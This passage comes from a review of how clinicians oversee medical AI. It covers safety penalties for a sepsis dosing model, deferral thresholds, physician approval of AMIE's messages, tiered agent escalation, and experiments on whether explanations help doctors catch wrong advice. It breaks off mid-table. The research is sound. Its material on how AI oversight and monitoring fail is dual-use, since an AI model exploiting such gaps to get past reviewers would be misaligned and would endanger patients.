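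Habli and colleagues see a more general weakness in safety cases that developers write once and never update. Staff change how they work after a tool arrives, and treatments change too, so assumptions that were true at launch may become false. If a doctor makes the final decision, the case also has to cover how that doctor behaves with the tool, which nobody can fully predict. Habli and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the case with data from real use. These updates would be even more important for the agents in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, which adjust their behaviour in response to clinicians' overrides.

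### Testing the AI Clinician on four dangerous choices

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. No one can say exactly which dose is right in sepsis, but some choices are clearly risky. The researchers defined four of these with the help of expert clinicians. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

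| Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, with low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, with high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

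Doctors made one of these choices at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points, or about 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended them 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points, set by trial and error, for each dangerous choice, and the count fell to 18,929. That is 12% fewer than the doctors but only about 6% fewer than the original model.

Retraining did not seem to reduce the model's performance much. Its estimated value, a score based on the rewards its choices would be likely to earn, fell from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' decisions scored 0. Some of this fall is automatic, because the new score subtracts the penalties. The score is also an estimate of what would have happened if doctors had acted differently, based on records of what they did. Festor and colleagues did not try to estimate whether more patients would have survived, because the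 methods for doing so are unreliable.

The comparison with doctors may be unfair to them. Patients whose very low blood pressure went untreated tended to be otherwise fairly well, and their doctors may have decided to tolerate it. Some patients were probably at the end of life, although Festor and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. Doctors also raise blood pressure on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages. The database doesn't record these reasons, so the count probably includes some correct choices.

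The designers set the penalties in advance and the doctor decides on every dose, as in Jia and colleagues' redesign. The doctor also has to watch for every danger outside the four definitions, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure, an example Festor and colleagues mention.

### Deferring cases to a clinician

A system designed with deferral hands the decision to a clinician when the clinician's judgement is likely to be more reliable than its own output, and decides all other cases itself.

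The usual rule relies on the model's confidence score, s. Let m(s) be the model's error rate on past cases with that score, and h(s) the clinician's error rate on the same cases. The system defers when:

h(s) < m(s)

To find the threshold, designers need past cases for which they have the model's score, a clinician's opinion and the correct answer. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such scans, with these invented results:

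| Model's confidence | Scans | Model's errors | Clinician's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 6 | 24 |
| Medium | 300 | 18 | 15 |
| Low | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49 | 49 |

The model and the clinician each make 49 errors when working alone. Under the rule, the system keeps the high-confidence scans and defers the other 400, which reduces the total to 31. If it defers only the 100 low-confidence scans, the total is 34. A hospital short of radiologists might reasonably choose the second threshold, because the first requires 300 more readings to prevent three more errors.

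CoDoC, a deferral system that Google researchers introduced in 2023, uses a model's confidence scores to draw on the strengths of the AI and the clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* tests a related division of work on liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. On an accuracy index where 1 is perfect, the combined system scored 0.92 on patients from the original source and 0.87 and 0.86 on two outside groups. A hospital that adopts such a system would have to check its confidence threshold on the hospital's own patients, because a confidence score may not mean the same thing there.

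The simple rule gives all errors equal weight, although missing a collapsed lung is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary second look. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* shows how much the choice of rule can matter by simulating two ways to combine an AI system's readings of chest X-rays with those of one emergency physician. If a finding counts when either reports it, they catch 90.0% of real findings, but specificity, the share of absent findings they correctly rule out, falls to 90.0% from the AI's 97.0%. If both must report it, specificity rises to 99.5%, but they catch only 45.0% of real findings.

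The second combination resembles a human in the loop who must confirm every AI finding. It protects patients from false alarms much better than from missed disease. However, the figures come from separate readings, and a physician who sees the AI's answer may change her own.

In a deferral system, the designers set the threshold for deferral before use, and the clinician has full control of the deferred cases. Nobody reviews the other cases, so nobody catches a mistake the system makes confidently. A falsely low pressure reading from a kinked line could cause such a mistake, because nothing in the data would look uncertain. Tests on records also assume that clinicians will be as accurate on a list of only hard cases as they were on the ordinary mixture. Trials of AI triage in breast screening, a related design, can test this kind of assumption in practice.

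The method is hard to apply to the dosing tool. Radiologists can often check a scan against a later diagnosis, but many vasopressor decisions have no agreed correct answer, so nobody can calculate m(s) or h(s).

### Withholding advice until a physician approves it

Google's guardrailed AMIE interviews patients by text but does not tell them what it has concluded until a physician approves the message. AMIE stands for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. In the version that Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe, a consultation has four stages:

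1. The AI takes the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it.
2. Throughout the interview, a separate guardrail program checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the program rewrites it, making up to three attempts.
3. The AI writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
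4. A primary care physician reads the note and the transcript, edits the note or the draft message if necessary, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Individual medical advice means a patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation about treatment, tests or referral. When an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, the AI replied that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at that time.

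Vedadi and colleagues tested the system in 60 scripted scenarios. Actors played each patient three times: once with the AI, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The AI and the clinicians all worked by text under the same ban on giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

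| Measure | AI | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning-sign questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

These figures don't show that the AI is a better clinician in ordinary practice. Physicians normally explain their thinking as they go, and few are used to taking a history by text without giving any advice. Vedadi and colleagues, who work for Google's parent company, warn against using the results to judge the human groups' performance in real care. What counts as "advice" is also unclear. Three people who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations agreed on 80% of them.

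The overseeing physicians made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than they improved them. Their edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis in 21.7% of the AI's cases (about thirteen) and raised it in 6.7% (about four). The arithmetic of error checking suggests that any check on a fairly accurate model carries this risk. Edits to the human groups' notes generally helped.

The review may still have been useful. The physicians consistently corrected details that the AI had invented or misremembered, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. A score for diagnosis doesn't capture either of these well. The physicians also had no training in the task and could not question the patient themselves. Vedadi and colleagues add that the pattern could be a form of regression towards the mean, in which unusually good or bad results tend to be followed by more average ones. Even so, the independent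 raters judged the final decision appropriate in only half of the AI's cases. In 43.3%, they thought the physician had not edited the message to the patient properly.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing the AI's work than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. They still found the task demanding, partly because the AI's notes were long.

The guardrail and the approval requirement are fixed before use, while the physician controls the diagnosis, the plan and whether to send anything. Physicians in the study were instructed to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, but no real patient depended on them. Scripted scenarios also cannot show whether a physician would keep reading the transcripts carefully after several months of mostly good notes.

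### Using AI agents to check one another

Another approach puts several AI agents between the model and the clinician, so that people see only the cases that need them. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, arranged language-model agents in three tiers, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent reports a level of risk, its confidence, its reasons and whether the case should go higher. The rule for moving a case up is:

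escalate = (any agent asks for it, or the tier agrees on it) and the next tier accepts

One agent can raise a concern that the others missed, but the tier above can send the case back. A final agent reads all the opinions and gives the answer.

The system also refers cases for human review. It often did so when the agents' confidence was above 0.90, because they had rated the risk as high or critical. A deferral rule based on confidence alone would have missed many of those cases. This suggests that a dosing tool should refer large dose increases to the doctor even when the model's confidence is high.

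Kim and colleagues report that the tiered system outperformed the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it scored 62.0% on a set of medical triage problems, compared with 57.1% for the next best method. The triage score measures how often the system's choice matched a specified ethical priority, not how often treatment was correct. Removing the first-tier agents reduced performance the most on another benchmark, and using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. Catching errors early apparently avoids the need for an expensive specialist agent later.

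In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%. This suggests that the agents had left mistakes a person could correct. Agents assigned different roles may also share blind spots if they all run on the same model.

The designers set the tiers and the escalation rule, software assigns the agents at the start of each case, and the clinician decides only on what the agents escalate to her. Benchmark questions can't show whether a clinician would be available when the agents ask for help, or how many requests a busy ward could handle.

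### Expanding what a system may do in stages

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose that a system should earn the right to act. Their team includes staff of a company, healthPrecision, and they published the proposal in April. It has three levels:

- At level 1, the AI watches for problems and alerts people to them.
- At level 2, it recommends changes and helps prepare messages, and a person reviews everything.
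- At level 3, it takes a limited direct part in clearly defined tasks, under continued supervision.

While the A0 to A4 scale describes how much a system may do, Zabolotnii and colleagues are more concerned with when it may do more. They would keep a core of fixed clinical rules beneath the AI that staff can inspect. Models that are cheap to run would screen incoming work, stronger models would examine doubtful cases, and people would handle the serious or unresolved ones. They argue that sending every doubtful output straight to a person would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

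Moving to level 3 requires "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior". A hospital would have to turn this into a test that a system could fail. For the sepsis tool, it might require 5,000 recommendations in a row with no unexplained doubling of the dose, and return the tool to level 2 the first time one occurred. Reviewers would also have to record the good recommendations they rejected, or the hospital could mistake poor reviewing for a poor model. The proposal is a design argument and doesn't yet provide evidence that hospitals using these stages would have fewer accidents.

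Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes is an established example of a system that acts directly but within limits. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the flow from an insulin pump within set limits. Clinicians and patients choose the settings beforehand, and in most systems the patient still has to enter meals. If the sensor signal fails for long enough, the pump returns to a preset insulin rate.

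A norepinephrine pump has no equally good fallback. A rate that suits the patient now may be dangerous two hours later, and stopping the drug can make the blood pressure collapse. If the pressure signal failed, the least bad option might be to keep the pump at its last rate and call a nurse immediately. A hospital would therefore need to know how quickly a nurse could reach the bed at night before letting the tool adjust the pump by itself.

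## Experiments on explanations built in and added afterwards

An explanation protects patients only if it helps someone notice a mistake, whereas a dose limit works even if the doctor doesn't understand the model. The person who notices may be an engineer checking the model before anyone uses it, or a doctor deciding about one patient. The best-known success came from checking a model before use, but most experiments have tested doctors deciding about patients.

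### The case for an interpretable model

Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI*, a conceptual chapter about AI in general, that explainability is "not a feature that can be added afterwards". They want developers to choose the more explainable model whenever it performs well enough. They also want each explanation to come with a control that lets a person who disagrees with the reasoning step in immediately.

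Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation of an opaque model must differ from the model somewhere, because if the two matched perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

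Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose the sepsis tool sets its dose mainly from lactate, and lactate tends to rise with heart rate in the hospital's records. A simple explanatory model based on heart rate could reproduce most of the doses and lead the doctor to think heart rate was the reason, although the tool had barely used it.

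Rudin also points out that people often have to combine a model's output with information the model doesn't have. In the case of the kinked arterial line, a doctor with a points table can cross out the points for low pressure and add up the rest. With an opaque model, she has to guess how much of the recommended 0.30 came from the false reading.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that this is often untrue for structured data, such as a table of laboratory results. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, and that some fields might need an opaque model, though she had not come across one. Her argument therefore applies better to a dosing tool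 that works from charts than to a system that reads scans.

### The model that learned asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned an if-then rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

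The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The score is the chance that a model rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. But the researchers decided not to try the networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective.

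Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalised additive model. This kind of model gives each feature its own graph and adds up the results:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs of features

Log odds are another way of writing a probability, one that lets the separate contributions be added together. The model had 46 single features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could inspect all of it in 56 graphs. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, it scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a more complex and less readable method. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy in this comparison.

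The new model also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but now anyone could see this on the asthma graph and change it. Suppose a patient's other features add up to log odds of −2.1. With invented scores for asthma, the prediction changes like this:

| Asthma term | Score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned from the records | −0.3 | 8.3% |
| Removed | 0 | 10.9% |
| Redrawn by an expert | +0.3 | 14.2% |

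If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 10%, the original model sends this patient home and both edited versions admit her.

Choosing how to correct the model takes medical judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, removes the asthma effect and calls this a conservative edit, because the true risk may well be above average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing information about treatment and then retraining the model, which would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk.

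Someone also has to recognise that a graph is wrong. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk as well. They suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before removing either term. On a graph, a surprising pattern that is real looks just like one caused by how doctors treated the patients. The pneumonia work is good evidence that experts can find and repair a dangerous error in an interpretable model, but it is a case study of a model and doesn't measure whether doctors who use the model make better decisions.

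### Correcting a finding inside the model

An additive model suits a table of measurements, but a graph for each pixel of an X-ray would mean nothing to a doctor. A concept bottleneck model instead turns the image into a short list of findings that clinicians already use, then calculates its output from those findings alone. If a clinician changes a finding, the output changes too.

Suppose such a model estimates the probability of heart failure from two findings on a chest X-ray, each scored from 0 to 1:

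log odds of heart failure = −2 + 2 × (enlarged heart) + 1.5 × (fluid in the lungs)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model scores the enlarged heart at 0.9 and the fluid at 0.8, which gives a probability of 73%. A radiologist notices that the image came from a portable machine, which can make a normal heart look large. She changes the first score to 0, and the probability falls to 31%. Unlike an ordinary override, this lets her correct only the finding she knows is wrong and keep the rest of the model's work.

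A dosing tool could treat "the pressure reading is reliable" as one of its findings. A doctor who saw the kinked line could switch that finding off, and the tool would recalculate without the reading. This works only if the designers put that finding on the list. The first stage is usually an opaque network, so the radiologist can see that the model found an enlarged heart but not why. If the list leaves out something important, the model may be less accurate than one that uses the whole image.

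### Why a heat map can look right when the model is wrong

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Feature scores show how much each input influenced the output when the data are numbers. One common method, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single patient. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey of the field, classifies LIME as a post hoc explanation.

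A heat map shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but not how the model uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", because these maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. On a chest X-ray, a heat map could highlight the lower left lung whether a diagnosis of pneumonia is correct or not. A doctor may find the map reassuring in both cases, because she would look at the lung too.

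Feature scores can also mislead when they rank inputs by importance without showing whether each one raised or lowered the predicted risk. In a bar chart of such scores for the pneumonia model, asthma might appear near the top. Doctors expect asthma to matter in a lung infection, so the chart would look sensible even though the model treats asthma as protective. Some post hoc explanations could reveal this kind of error, such as a chart that shows the direction of each effect.

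*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) warns that heat maps can depend on details of how programmers implement them. LIME may also fail where a model's output changes abruptly between similar patients, which is a particular concern for a dosing tool prone to sudden jumps.

### Clinicians shown image explanations and feature scores

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers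 had deliberately made the model systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

The biased models relied on patient characteristics that should not have determined the diagnosis. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

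| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't show a useful benefit, but it can't rule one out.

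Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations doesn't account for this result. In one example from the university, the biased model estimated age from bone density, and the heat map correctly highlighted bones instead of lungs. Some clinicians did not act on that warning and diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. This is a problem for US guidance that relies on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation. Live Science reports that the heat maps appeared only when the model scored a diagnosis at 50 or more out of 100, so clinicians got no explanation when a model wrongly ruled out a disease.

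Researchers at Imperial College London tested the effect of explanations on the decision in the sepsis example. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each used a computer to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by the AI, or the AI's dose with a ranking of the features behind it.

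The AI's advice changed the average vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with no advice, with or without the explanation. The fluid dose changed by 90 millilitres an hour with the AI alone and by 85 with the explanation added. Doctors who found the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more or less closely than the others. Hospitals should therefore be careful with surveys in which staff say they like an explanation.

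No one knew the correct doses, so these numbers measure influence, not accuracy. Some doctors also complained that the features in the ranking made little physiological sense. AI may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors can't see, but designers may not be able to persuade doctors by explaining those patterns accurately.

The same team then had 19 intensive care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). An AI screen showed them safe and unsafe doses alongside four explanations. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase went to the recommended dose. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations when the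 advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

The doctors' final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 away from the unsafe advice but only 0.04 away from the safe advice. They seem to have resisted the dangerous doses without studying the explanations much more closely. If doctors can recognize an extreme dose from the number alone, explanations need to help them catch errors that look ordinary, such as the doubling to 0.30.

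### Why studies need to include wrong advice

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but every piece of diagnostic advice in the study was correct. Under those conditions, explanations that make people more willing to agree with the AI will improve their accuracy, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone reject a mistake.

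Heat maps may add little even when the AI helps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of these eight compared three kinds of explanation in 118 people and found that "what if" examples, which show how an image would have to change to get a different answer, did best for understanding and trust. However, the participants were not experts, and better understanding and trust do not necessarily mean that people catch more errors.

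There is some evidence in the other direction. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a 2025 study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, found that when both the person and the AI had started with the wrong answer, seeing the reasons for the AI's mistake sometimes moved the person towards the correct one. An explanation can therefore prompt someone to think again, although experienced clinicians with heavy workloads may respond differently.

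### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge more easily than a coloured patch on an image. The model produces these reasons itself, without a separate explanation method. This still doesn't make it interpretable, because the reader can't confirm that the text describes the calculation that produced the answer.

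Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images, answering in free text. One group had no AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, already an old model when the study appeared in April 2026, and the researchers left its mistakes in. One of these groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

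| Advice | Share of cases where the model was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often they followed advice when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

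Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, which doctors followed far too often. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether they saw the reasoning or a bare diagnosis. The reasoning had a clear advantage in overall accuracy, 7.2 points over the bare diagnosis, but little of that seems to come from catching the model's mistakes.

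Better advice may explain part of the gap. The model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and one extra correct case could add up to 5 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better advice from the effect of the format. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The second analysis removes many of the cases where the format could have made a difference, so neither result settles the question.

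The radiologists do not seem to have judged the advice by the quality of its reasoning. When the model gave the right diagnosis with faulty step-by-step reasons, they followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more than the 90.8% when the reasons were sound. This did no harm in those cases because the diagnosis was correct, but a doctor who overlooks faulty reasoning may also do so when the diagnosis is wrong.

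### Whether tested accuracy is enough

None of these experiments with clinicians compared an interpretable model with a post hoc explanation of an opaque one. Jabbour and colleagues and the neurosurgeon study used heat maps, the Imperial College studies added explanations to an AI's doses, and Spitzer and colleagues used a language model's own text. Their disappointing results are evidence against explanations added to opaque models, but they don't show that interpretable models would do better, because a doctor might ignore a points table as readily as a heat map.

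A fair comparison would give doctors the same patients and the same recommendations, some of them wrong, in three forms: the output alone, the output with a post hoc explanation, and the output of an interpretable model that they could inspect and correct. It would count the errors they caught and the correct recommendations they rejected.

Some critics think this line of research has the wrong emphasis. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often has to act on incomplete knowledge of causes. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. He thought that showing a system is accurate through careful testing can matter more than explaining how it gets its answers.

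The asthma example is a hard case for this view. Patients with asthma in the test records had received the same intensive care as those in the training records, so a model that treated asthma as protective would score well on both. Removing the dangerous asthma term could even lower the score slightly. London could fairly answer that researchers should test the model in its intended use instead of on old records. But if the model were deciding who went home, such a test might reveal the error only after patients with asthma had died, so it is much safer to look for the error by reading the model first.

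Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam raised a different objection in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to show a clinician whether to trust a particular decision, and that people who rely on them may feel safer than they should. They recommended thorough validation instead. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published two years later, fits their warning well. Their objection applies most strongly to explanations used at the bedside, and less to those specialists use to look for faults before launch.

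### Two proposals for using explanations in safety work

Two proposals from 2025 would make explanation part of development, with developers planning and testing explanations before a system reaches patients. Neither requires an interpretable model, so the model itself may stay opaque. Rudin would not accept either proposal as a substitute for an interpretable model.

The Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) is the work of Robert Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher. It is not an official NHS framework. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, starts from DCB0129 and DCB0160, the standards behind the safety cases that health software in England already needs. They don't say what evidence about an AI model's reasoning a safety case should contain. Gigiu adds five checkpoints:

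1. When identifying hazards, developers examine which features the model relies on overall.
2. During validation, they check explanations of individual predictions against clinical expectations.
3. In clinical evaluation, clinicians try out the explanations.
4. Before release, the safety case links these findings to the remaining risks.
5. After release, staff watch for changes in the model's explanations over time.

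In Gigiu's simulated example, feature scores show that a sepsis warning model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers record the hazard, retrain the model and check the scores again. This resembles the case of the asthma rule, except that a post hoc method finds the problem. Gigiu uses such evidence to support other safety tests and does not treat it as conclusive, which is sensible given how unstable SHAP and LIME can be. Nobody had tried the framework in a working NHS service when he published it, and he recommends starting with lower-risk tools.

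*Before the Clinic* makes a two-part proposal for the period before clinical evaluation. Under the first part, Transparent Design, developers should show what drove each prediction and how the system works as a whole. The second part, Operable Design, concerns reliability. Developers should check whether about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event, whether the system reports its uncertainty, and whether it can handle missing data.

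Bakumenko and colleagues also want developers to test the explanations themselves:

- **Deletion.** If an explanation says that blood pressure drove the dose, removing blood pressure should change the dose substantially.
- **Sanity.** If developers change the model's internal settings, the explanation should change too.
- **Stability.** Two nearly identical patients should get similar explanations.

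These checks are more demanding than asking whether a heat map looks reasonable, and a developer could run them on the dosing tool without involving a patient. Bakumenko and colleagues avoid calling the result "explainability" because only studies with clinicians can show whether an explanation is useful. They have not yet tested whether teams that follow their principles produce better systems. Passing the checks would also not solve the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found. A heat map that correctly pointed to a patient's bones might well pass all three, and some clinicians would still accept the wrong diagnosis.

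## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the system's errors

Researchers measure how often clinicians catch an AI system's errors by giving them cases with known answers and making some of the system's advice wrong. In most of these experiments, clinicians accepted a large share of the wrong advice, sometimes after reaching the right answer themselves.

### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

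Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice when a system that has been working well starts to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). The 48 participants were 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI.

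The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the next three. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half worked under cognitive forcing, which meant they listened, recorded their own answer and their confidence in it, and only then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers provide a baseline for performance without the AI. This baseline stayed stable across the four blocks, so the recordings were not getting harder.

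The accuracy of participants' final answers across both groups fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants caught 58.33% of its errors there, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing.

Cognitive forcing, in which participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, did not help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, these participants were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who switched to the AI's answer in that block gave up a correct one.

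Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants in the cognitive forcing group became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

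The decline was hard to see because nobody told the participants the right answers, so they could only notice how often the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings and the AI about 96%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 22% of recordings. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree on 44%, or about four in a block of ten. But four or more disagreements would also occur in about one block in six while the AI was still 96% accurate. The doctor also can't tell which of them is making the mistakes.

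The experiment always presented the blocks in the same order, so order effects are possible, although the stable baseline makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. The last block combined the AI's failure with the mismatched pictures, so nobody can separate their effects. Real malfunctions are also likely to be subtler than a fall to 0%. Participants could not examine a patient or check vital signs. Nearly half reported no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results.

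### Two definitions of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues offer two ways to define success:

1. The human and the AI together do better than the AI alone.
2. The human and the AI together do no worse than the human alone.

When the AI was 90% accurate, participants did no better than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it.

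Each definition is too easy to meet in some conditions. If the AI is always wrong, a person tossing a coin meets the first. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a doctor who is right 85% of the time on her own can meet the second by accepting everything, without overseeing the AI at all. A hospital therefore needs to test for both, and to repeat the tests if the AI's accuracy changes.

The first definition restates the inequality from the engineering argument in words, and the first block shows how wrong overrides can defeat the purpose of a check. The AI was correct on nine recordings in ten, while participants were correct on roughly eight. To score that low, they must have rejected at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers, even if they caught none of its errors.

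### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

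| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
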